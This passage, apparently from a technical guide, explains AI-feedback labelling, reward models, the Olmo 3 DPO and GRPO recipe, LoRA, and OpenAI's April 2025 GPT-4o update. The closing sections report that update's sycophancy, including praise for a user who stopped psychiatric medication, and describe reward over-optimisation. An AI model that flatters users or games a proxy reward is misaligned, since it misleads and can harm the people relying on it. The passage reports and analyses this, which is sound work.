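Buying labels also takes planning. Lambert writes that suppliers schedule their workers weeks ahead, especially for mathematics and code, so a buyer can't always postpone the work by a month. The buyer's training and testing software has to be ready when the first batch arrives. Otherwise the buyer can't tell the supplier what to change, and the labels become outdated as the model changes. A team hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week of a six-week contract. Inexperienced teams may see none and still have to keep paying for labels on answers from a model they don't trust. In 2023, Interconnects estimated that training a model the way Meta did needed at least six to ten people, whereas one to three could produce a good model with SFT.

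### How a model replaces the labeller

AI feedback keeps the reward model and the reinforcement learning but takes the preference labels from a language model. Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), named after the list of written principles, or constitution, that guides the labelling. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers in the light of the principles, then learned to imitate the rewritten versions. In the second, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. Anthropic used these verdicts as labels for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. (Its 2026 constitution for Claude plays a broader part in training.)

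That project didn't test whether AI labels were as good as human ones. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did, using Google's PaLM 2 models. They produced each label as follows:

1. They gave the labelling model a description of a good answer, the request, and two candidate answers numbered 1 and 2.
2. The model wrote out its reasons for thinking one answer better.
3. They added those reasons to the prompt and read off the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as its next token.
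4. They repeated the process with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the two results.

Averaging over both orders corrects for a model's tendency to choose an answer because of its position. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders 18% of the time, and the smallest 56%.

The result is a probability, which carries more information than a single human choice. Suppose the shop's principles call for being kind but making no exceptions to the returns policy. For the customer on day 41, the labelling model gives the reply that offers a repair an 80% chance of being better when the two replies are shown in one order and 60% when they are swapped, so the label is the average, 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula from InstructGPT, the reward model learns to score that reply log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, higher than the other. With a 95% label, the gap would be 2.9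 points.

### Human and AI labels compared

Lee and colleagues trained one set of small models with human labels and another with AI labels, then had people judge the models' responses. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful conversations, and responding harmlessly in provocative ones.

| Human judgement | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
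| Same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful conversation: preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless replies (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two kinds of model directly, they preferred each about equally often on the first two tasks. Much of the apparent gain in summarising came from length, because both kinds of training made summaries more than 20% longer and people tend to prefer longer ones.

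Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure covers two passes through GPT-4 at 2023 prices, each with 830 tokens of input and 61 of output: 2 × (830 × $0.00003 + 61 × $0.00006) ≈ $0.06. The human figure is based on 304 words of reading at Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words. The experiment itself used labels from PaLM 2 and human labels from existing collections, so neither figure is its actual cost. The human figure also leaves out the cost of training labellers and is well below Lambert's range. Lambert puts an AI label in 2026 at less than one cent, so labelling a set the size of Meta's would cost under $15,000.

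With AI feedback, some of the work of writing guidelines for people becomes writing a prompt for the labelling model. For summaries, the model agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time when simply asked which answer was better, and 78.0% when given a detailed prompt that asked for reasons. People then preferred the resulting assistant's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length.

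The team also tried doing without a trained reward model. During reinforcement learning, a prompted model rated each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. In 60% of comparisons (56% adjusted for length), the resulting summaries beat those from a system that used a reward model trained on the same small labeller's verdicts. Rating answers directly avoids stale labels, because the prompted model can rate whatever the assistant writes, but it requires running a full language model on every answer during training.

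### The labelling model's biases

The main objection to AI feedback is that the assistant will copy the biases of the model that labels its answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces noise. If three people each independently pick the better answer 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, and adding more people raises that further. But if a model always picks confident answers over correct ones, collecting a million of its labels won't correct the bias.

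Human labels don't remove the problem. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the summaries trained on human labels were almost as long as those trained on AI labels. The reward model can also add biases of its own. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined openly available reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and found that they carry over biases from the models they started as. Developers can correct a bias they know about, as Lee and colleagues did by swapping the order of the answers. The objection is strongest for biases that nobody has thought to check, and for preferences specific to one company, which a general-purpose model has no information about.

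One compromise is to have people label only the pairs that the model is likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair, then trained a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they measured how much higher the reward model scored the labelled winner than the loser. A large gap meant that the label fitted the general pattern, while a small or negative gap suggested a hard case or a mistake.

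People labelled pairs from the doubtful end of the list. The team reversed the labels with the most negative gaps without human review, since these were almost certainly wrong. It then trained a new reward model on the AI labels it trusted most and on the human labels, which it repeated several times to give them more weight. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labelled the rest.

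On Anthropic's collection of conversations, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate, and adding human labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy to 89.6%. On summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The same procedure without human labels brought almost no improvement. Xu and colleagues then used the labels to train assistants with DPO, which works directly on preference pairs. On conversations, the assistant trained on AI labels was no better than the SFT model, winning 49.2% of comparisons. The RLTHF version won 58.1%, and one trained entirely on human labels won 55.7%. On summaries, the assistant trained on AI labels won 59.2%, the RLTHF version 62.3%, and the one trained on human labels 60.2%.

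These results probably overstate how well the method works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the assistants, so a bias shared by AI models would not show up. Reward models that Lee and colleagues trained on human labels for similar data reached only 72% to 79% accuracy, which suggests that Xu and colleagues' test pairs were easier or had cleaner labels.

RLTHF can also miss mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently, because the reward model learns them as part of the pattern and the affected pairs end up at the trusted end of the list. Xu and colleagues had people check a sample from that end, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. A sample that small would reveal a gross misunderstanding of the task but could easily miss a subtler bias. A team using this method would benefit from checking more of the trusted labels.

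### Reward-model accuracy and practice in 2026

RewardBench, the best-known test of reward models, pairs each request with a better and a worse answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 93.6% for its own reward model with 8 billion weights and 86.7% for a prompted GPT-4o. On the hard chat questions, they scored 89.7% and 76.1%. These scores are much higher than Meta's 63%, but Meta's pairs included near-ties, which are harder to judge than RewardBench's clear winners.

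Newer tests are harder. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes RM-Bench as testing whether a reward model prefers a polished answer to a plainer one with better content. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases. Most of them set one good answer against three bad ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). If a reward model had an independent 90% chance of scoring the good answer above each bad one, it would get only about 73% of these cases right.

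The best kind of reward model depends on the task. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) compared models that output only a score, like InstructGPT's, with language models that give a verdict in words. On mathematical reasoning, most scoring models were right about 70% of the time, while language models exceeded 90%.

A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better assistant. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, reward models trained on AI labels agreed with human choices 2 to 8 percentage points less often than those trained on human labels, yet the assistants trained with them were as good or better. The detailed labelling prompt also produced a less accurate reward model than the simple one (74.2% against 77.9%), but better summaries. A team choosing a reward model therefore still has to train an assistant with it and have people judge the answers.

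Leading developers now use both human and AI preference labels, but they don't publish the proportions. Lambert says the sources of preference labels are more mixed than those of SFT examples, most of which models now write. In *Lecture 7*, he says that AI-generated training data worked only once models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. He advises beginners to try AI feedback first, and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data along with its collection methods.

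## An open training recipe: preference fine-tuning with and without a reward model

Olmo 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in late 2025. Ai2 published the data, code and logs for every stage, along with intermediate weights, so outsiders can check or repeat the recipe. The release includes all of the preference pairs, which Ai2 made with language models instead of human labellers. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting a model's training data, reran the last training stages for the smaller model and needed only eight GPUs for DPO.

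*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, each in two versions. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, then DPO on preference pairs, and then a form of GRPO, which scores the model's own new answers.

### Data, computing and cost

The table shows the final training runs for the 32-billion-weight models. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

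| Stage | Training data | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 6 trillion tokens | 1,102,842 | $2.2 million |
| SFT on reasoning (both versions) | 2.25 million examples | 18,070 | $36,000 |
| Think: DPO | 200,000 pairs | 661 | $1,300 |
| Think: GRPO | 105,000 requests | 95,900 | $192,000 |
| Instruct: further SFT | 2.15 million examples | 647 | $1,300 |
| Instruct: DPO | 260,000 pairs | 775 | $1,600 |
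| Instruct: GRPO | 172,000 requests | 5,706 | $11,000 |

The GPU-hours come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026). Two of its three authors work at Ai2. The $2 price is Ai2's assumption. SFT, DPO and GRPO together took 9% of the GPU-hours for Think and 2% for Instruct. DPO alone took less than 0.1% for each.

Ai2 puts the cost of the first 32-billion-weight Think model at $2.75 million, counting all 1,024 GPUs in its cluster for the 56 days the work took. The base model took 47 of those days and the later stages took nine, or 16% of the time. Those nine days included trying four learning rates for SFT, comparing the results, and restarting reinforcement learning after faults. Ai2 later continued the GRPO run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. That extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours, so Morrison and colleagues' count of 95,900 probably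 leaves out part of the run.

Ai2 used 67,269 GPU-hours on DPO across both model sizes, but only 1,947 of them were for the final runs. Experiments took the rest, or about 34 hours for every hour of a final run. They also took 93% of the computing for SFT and over 91% of that for reinforcement learning. While Ai2 was developing the recipe on its smaller model, testing took 10% to 20% of the computing because reasoning models write such long answers. In all, Olmo 3 took 8.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $17 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That total excludes 4.9 million hours on a supercomputer with a different kind of processor, where Ai2 generated training data. It also excludes salaries, and the report lists 67 authors.

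Morrison and colleagues knew of no earlier breakdown by stage, and figures from large laboratories are only partly comparable. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 Think used 9% as many GPU-hours as training its base model, compared with about 5% for DeepSeek R1. Morrison and colleagues also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs, as opposed to experiments, make up 10% to 23% of research computing at three major AI companies. At Ai2, they made up 18%.

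Ai2 might have gotten better results by using more computing for reinforcement learning. Scores were still rising when Ai2 ran out of computing and stopped the Olmo 3.1 run. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of total computing for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million weights to 28% for models with 680 million. Those models are tiny, so the best share could be quite different at 32 billion weights.

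### What each stage added

The scores below are for the 32-billion-weight models, with Olmo 3.1 as the final version of each.

| Test | Instruct: SFT | DPO | GRPO | Think: SFT | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (obeying precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
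| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 83.6 |

DPO improved chat the most, while GRPO most improved mathematics and, for Think, instruction following. GRPO also undid some of DPO's gains in chat, and for Think it undid all of them.

Ai2 didn't test whether a prompt could have produced any of these gains. Instruct's rise in mathematics is less impressive than it looks, because Ai2 built it from Think's SFT model, which scores 66.2. A second round of SFT taught the model to answer directly, and its score fell to 8.2. A prompt asking for long, step-by-step working might have recovered some of the difference, but the answers would have been longer.

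### Preference pairs from a strong model and a weak one

Ai2 labeled most of its pairs according to which model wrote each answer, without having a person or a model compare the two. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the answer marked as better, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the other. Some labels must be wrong, since the small model will occasionally give the better answer, but the large model is much better on average.

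Ai2 tested this method on an early 7-billion-parameter Think model, which averaged 70.3 on ten tests. Further SFT on the large model's answers lowered the average to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, each paired with one from the small model, raised it to 72.9. SFT probably didn't help because the Think model had already learned from better examples, but the model could still learn from the contrast between good and bad answers.

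For Instruct, Ai2 added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. The first attempt brought no improvement, apparently because nearly all the answers were good and the two in each pair differed too little. Ai2 then included answers from weak models for every request and used the worst answer as the rejected one. This worked much better, and combining the two kinds of pairs worked better than either alone. Larger models also write longer answers, so DPO could have taught Instruct to ramble. To prevent that, Ai2 limited the difference in length between the two answers in each chat pair to 100 tokens. Adding more pairs eventually lowered scores, at a different point for each kind of task.

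This technique can improve a model's general ability cheaply, but it can't capture a particular company's preferences. Qwen3 32B writes better emails than Qwen3 0.6B, but it has no information about whether the headphone shop would rather offer a refund or a repair.

### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO has the same aim as the PPO stage of InstructGPT, which is to maximise the average of

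*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)],

where π is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. PPO approaches this goal by trial and error. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out how DPO avoids the search.

**Step 1: write down the best possible model.** For any request *x*, the model that maximises the formula is

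π\*(*y*|*x*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/β</sup> / *Z*(*x*).

The best model starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers. *Z*(*x*) is the sum of π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) e<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/β</sup> over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the reference model finds them equally likely, and one scores a point higher. With β = 1, the best model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, which weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference model, it gives that answer more than 99.99% of the time.

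No other model does better than π\*, because the aim can be rewritten in terms of π\* as β log *Z*(*x*) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, the model in training. The second subtracts β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise.

**Step 2: solve for the reward.** Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because there are far too many possible answers. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

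*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π\*(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)] + β log *Z*(*x*).

**Step 3** is to subtract one answer's score from the other's, since the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference. Both answers respond to the same request, so β log *Z*(*x*) is the same for each and cancels out.

**Step 4: train on the pairs.** Putting that difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

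−log σ(β log [π(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub>|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub>|*x*)]).

Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the chosen answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. Everything in the formula is a probability that a language model can compute directly. The language model acts as its own reward model, and the score it gives an answer depends on how much more probable that answer has become since training began.

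Suppose the manager prefers the reply that offers a repair to the one that grants a refund when the customer wants his money back on day 41. Partway through training, the repair reply is 7.4 times as probable as it was in the reference model, and the refund reply is 0.37 times as probable. The logarithms of these ratios are +2 and −1. With β = 0.1, the margin between the replies is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. The implied chance that the manager prefers the repair is σ(0.3), or 57%, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or 0.55. At the start of training, both logarithms were 0, so the implied chance was 50% and the loss was 0.69.

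### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO needs two models in memory, the model being trained and the reference model, whereas PPO needs four. DPO also doesn't generate answers during training. The preference pairs and the reference model stay the same, so a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training, and then remove that model from memory.

DPO's main drawback is that it trains only on the answers in its dataset, which become outdated as the model changes, as happened with Meta's early comparisons. PPO scores the model's new answers, although the reward model may not detect their faults. Raheja and Pochhi cite a mathematical result that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best model only if its data covers everything the model might write, while PPO needs data covering only what the best model would write. Developers can narrow the gap by alternating DPO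 with rounds of collecting and labelling new answers, but this brings back some of the cost.

DPO also controls drift less directly than PPO. Its derivation includes the KL penalty, but the penalty applies only to DPO's target model and doesn't limit the updates made during training. If every label for a request favours the same answer, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows. Since the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, −1 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −1. DPO can therefore make the chosen answer less probable than it was at the start, provided the rejected one falls further, and some third answer that nobody has judged then becomes more likely.

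### GRPO and the price of rollouts

GRPO works like PPO but replaces the value model's estimates with a simple average. It generates several rollouts for the same request and compares each score with the average for the group:

advantage of rollout *i* = *r*<sub>*i*</sub> − average of *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*G*</sub>.

If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, a group of eight answers to a mathematics problem with two correct has an average score of 0.25. Every token in the correct answers then gets an advantage of +0.75 and becomes more probable, while every token in the wrong answers gets −0.25 and becomes less probable. If all eight answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the group does not change the model, so Ai2 discarded such groups and generated replacements.

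The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Ai2 left out this step because it gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

A reward model can produce the scores, but Ai2 didn't train one. Instead, programs compared mathematics results with known answers, ran tests on code, and checked whether responses to precise instructions met each requirement. No program could score open-ended chat, so Qwen3 32B scored each answer from 0 to 1.

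Ai2 also dropped the KL penalty, and Ettinger and colleagues report that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. That may be because a program that checks an answer is harder to exploit than a reward model. However, when Ai2 trained a model only on precise instructions, its chat scores fell as its instruction scores rose. Mixing in the other tasks prevented this in an experiment with the 7-billion-weight model, but the larger Think model still lost 9.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 between DPO and the end of GRPO.

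GRPO spends most of its time generating answers. In a typical Olmo 3 run, each step took 1,000 seconds to generate answers and 125 seconds to train on them. Generation took longer even though it should need only a third as many calculations as training. According to the formula in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a model with *P* weights needs about 2*P* calculations to process a token and 6*P* to train on one.

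Generating rollouts uses processors inefficiently because a model writes one token at a time. For each new token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it spends most of its time waiting for them. In training, the whole answer already exists, so the processor can work on thousands of tokens at once. In Ai2's speed tests, processors used about 1% of their arithmetic capacity when generating rollouts, compared with over 40% when training the base model.

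Long answers make this worse. During training, Think's answers averaged over 10,000 tokens and could reach 32,768. If each processor had waited for the longest answer in its batch, up to 54% of the computing would have been wasted, so Ai2 started a new answer whenever one finished. It also sent updated weights to the processors while they were still generating answers. These changes and other engineering work raised the speed from 881 to 2,949 tokens a second. The training processors were still idle about three-quarters of the time, and generation used 87% of the energy for the 32-billion-weight Think model's DPO and GRPO.

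GRPO takes far less compute when answers are short. The larger Instruct model's run trained on 564 million tokens, compared with 18.7 billion for Think, and took about one-seventeenth of the GPU-hours. Training an assistant to write 200-token emails would take even less.

### LoRA and memory

According to a survey by Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, memory often limits fine-tuning more than computing speed does. LoRA reduces memory use by training very few weights, and it works with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

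A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. One of the matrices in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. The number 16 is called the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

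*Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025) used LoRA with a rank of 16 for DPO on this model, with 10,000 preference pairs. Its standard setup adds LoRA to the attention matrices in every layer and trains about 13.6 million weights, or 0.17% of the total. The table compares the memory this needs with the memory needed to train all 8 billion weights, using a common rule of 16 bytes per trainable weight.

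| What memory has to hold | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights (2 bytes each) | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Added weights (2 bytes each) | None | 0.03 GB |
| Corrections to the trainable weights (2 bytes) | 16 GB | 0.03 GB |
| More precise copy of the trainable weights (4 bytes) | 32 GB | 0.05 GB |
| Running averages of past corrections (8 bytes) | 64 GB | 0.11 GB |
| Total | 128 GB | About 16.2 GB |

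Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the model's calculations. These grow with the length and number of the examples, and LoRA doesn't remove them. The LoRA run could still fit on one 80-gigabyte processor of the kind Ai2 used, while full fine-tuning would need at least two. The gap is wider for DPO, because full fine-tuning needs another 16 gigabytes for the reference model. LoRA needs no separate copy, since switching off the added weights turns the model back into the reference.

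A variant called QLoRA stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, which would reduce the frozen weights from 16 gigabytes to about 4. Türkoğlu notes that QLoRA's developers did not establish that it matches full fine-tuning for models with 33 billion or 65 billion weights.

LoRA saves less computing than memory. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that it needs about 67% as much computing as full fine-tuning. This fits the formula above, since about 2*P* of the 6*P* calculations per token are used to work out corrections to the original weights. LoRA skips those calculations because it leaves the original weights unchanged.

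Recent evidence suggests that LoRA often matches full fine-tuning when set up well. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* reports equal results in reinforcement learning, even at low ranks. One explanation is that a right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit of information per rollout, so LoRA has little to store. The guide also reports that LoRA works less well when added only to the attention matrices, as Chen and colleagues did, and that it needs a learning rate about ten times higher than full fine-tuning. Developers who reuse their old settings may wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

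With SFT, the amount of data matters more. Baseten (2025) trained models to write up clinical notes and found that ranks of 8 and above performed about as well as full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, the most it tried. Ranks 1 and 4 performed worse with 30,000 examples. Thinking Machines sells LoRA training and Baseten sells services for running models, so both have an interest in these results. However, Baseten's results agree with Thinking Machines' earlier work.

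LoRA and full fine-tuning can score equally on a task and still produce different models. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods change the weights in structurally different ways, so the models may behave differently on untested tasks. Chen and colleagues compared setups within LoRA and found that concentrating the added weights in the middle third of Llama's layers gave a lower DPO loss than spreading the same number over all the layers, but two AI judges preferred the answers from the model with the higher loss. A team choosing between setups should compare answers as well as losses.

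### Comparing PPO, DPO and GRPO

| | PPO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Scores for new answers | Fixed preference pairs | Scores for groups of new answers |
| Reward model or other scorer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Value model | Yes | No | No |
| Writes answers during training | Yes | No | Yes, several per request |

DPO is clearly the cheapest to run, but no method is consistently the best. Türkoğlu reports that in the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 judged summaries of Reddit posts and gave DPO a win rate of about 61%, against 57% for PPO. The largest models in those experiments had only 6 billion weights, and the win rates changed with the wording of the judge's prompt.

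*AgentArk* (2026) trained models with PPO and GRPO under the same reward model and got nearly identical results. PPO was ahead in most settings by less than a point, but GRPO used much less compute. In other studies, which method did better depended on the measure. *Debate as Reward* (2026) had models propose research ideas, and found that GRPO produced more novel ideas while PPO produced more feasible ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), which used number puzzles, PPO-trained models more often solved a puzzle on all 32 attempts, while GRPO-trained models more often solved it at least once. That comparison rests on a single PPO run. If the finding holds, PPO would suit a support desk that needs the same answer every time, and GRPO would suit a task where someone can pick the best of many attempts.

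The most careful comparison is *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which tested methods under identical conditions. A form of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but the ranking of methods changed with model size. The study also tested 20 published variants of DPO, and none reliably beat the original.

These results are a reason to distrust tables that take each method's score from a different paper. Raheja and Pochhi draw on more than 50 papers to advise on which method to use, and such papers differ in starting model, data, judge and tuning effort. Any of these can matter more than the algorithm. Even within Olmo 3, DPO added 15 points on AIME 2025 to the larger Instruct model and 4.5 to Think. Computing use is also hard to compare. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, argues that researchers should report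 how they divided their computing among rollouts, weight updates and scoring, since a single total doesn't show the split.

Ai2's experiments with the 7-billion-weight Think model compare the methods from the same starting point. SFT alone averaged 70.1 on ten tests. Adding DPO raised this to 72.7, adding GRPO to 71.9, and adding both to 74.1. These are single runs, so the gap between DPO and GRPO could be due to chance. The final DPO run for this model took 286 GPU-hours, and the final GRPO run took 9,760. These figures leave out the help DPO got from a larger and better model, which produced its training answers, whereas GRPO had to improve on the model's own attempts.

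The computing for DPO would cost the headphone shop almost nothing. The smaller Instruct model's run took 225 GPU-hours for 260,000 pairs. At that rate, 10,000 pairs would take about nine GPU-hours and cost $17, and 35 trial runs would cost about $600. Human labels for those pairs, at a dollar or more each, would cost at least $10,000.

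## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a faulty reward signal and an emergency prompt

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI had trained the update with SFT and reinforcement learning, and it had done well in tests before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong in training and testing.

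The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier.

### The thumbs-up signal

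OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each involved SFT on answers written by people or models, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals scoring every answer. A reward signal is any score that training is meant to raise, whether it comes from a reward model, a program or users. OpenAI's signals measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, and whether users like them. OpenAI decides how much weight to give each signal.

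The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are attractive as training data because users supply them for free and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users have no labelling guidelines, and they often click before they can know whether the advice was good. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and in its first statement it blamed too much focus on short-term reactions. Preference data collected for research can have a similar effect. In PRISM-X, a trial in which 530 people compared prompting with preference fine-tuning, the fine-tuning amplified sycophancy.

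How much harm a biased signal does depends on its weight. Suppose the headphone shop trains its assistant on two signals, a reward model based on the manager's choices and a score based on customers' thumbs. For the customer who wants his money back on day 41, the reward model scores the offer of a repair 1 point above a refund, while the customers' score puts the refund 1.5 points ahead. If the customers' score has weight *w* and the reward model has weight 1 − *w*, the repair's overall lead is

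(1 − *w*) × 1 − *w* × 1.5 = 1 − 2.5*w*.

The repair scores 0.25 points higher than the other reply at *w* = 0.3 and 0.25 points lower at *w* = 0.5. Reinforcement learning can turn this small difference in score into a large difference in behavior. If the two replies were equally likely before training and β = 0.1, the formula for the best possible model from the derivation of DPO implies that the assistant would offer the repair 92% of the time at *w* = 0.3 and 8% of the time at *w* = 0.5.

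OpenAI believes something like this happened to GPT-4o when the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave its reward signals. The update also included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called all this an early assessment. It reported no training runs that left out one change at a time, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to the problem.

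### The emergency prompt and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

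The prompt was the faster remedy, since staff could write and send it out on the day they recognised the problem, but it was incomplete. OpenAI says it was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, and gives no figures for how well it worked. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), a developer's commentary on OpenAI's post, calls it a temporary fix. The weights still made the model prone to flattery, so the new instructions had to counteract the training in every conversation. In Pulipaka and colleagues' later tests of this kind of prompt, telling models to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but didn't eliminate it, and made the replies colder.

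The rollback removed everything the update had added, including the improvements OpenAI wanted to keep. It didn't eliminate sycophancy in GPT-4o, which staff had been discussing as a risk for some time. It was quick only because OpenAI still had a working earlier version. A company that has deleted its old weights, or whose provider has retired the old model, would have to rely on a prompt until it could train again.

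Correcting the training takes longest. OpenAI said it would refine its training to steer the model away from sycophancy and give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but set no date. A corrected update would have taken more than two months at the earlier rate of five major updates in about a year.

A system prompt might also have been a safer way to test part of the update. One of OpenAI's aims was to make the default personality feel more intuitive, and tone is fairly easy to change with a prompt. OpenAI could have tried new wording on a small group of users and withdrawn it the same day, but a system prompt couldn't have replaced training on fresher data.

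### Why the score rises while quality falls

Over-optimisation happens because a reward signal is only a measurable stand-in for what people want. Early in training, answers with higher scores are usually better, but past some point true quality levels off and then falls while the score keeps rising. This can happen even when the reward model predicts people's choices well on ordinary answers.

Part of the reason is that choosing the highest scores also selects for errors in the reward model's favour. Suppose each score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error. If both follow bell curves, each extra point of score brings, on average,

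Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points of quality, where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, half of every apparent gain is an illusion. Quality still rises, though, so random error alone can't explain why it eventually falls.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) attributes the fall to drift in the language model's answers, which stop resembling the reward model's training data. The same drift made Meta's early comparisons outdated.

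Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this. Having people judge answers at every stage would have been too expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-weight reward model instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

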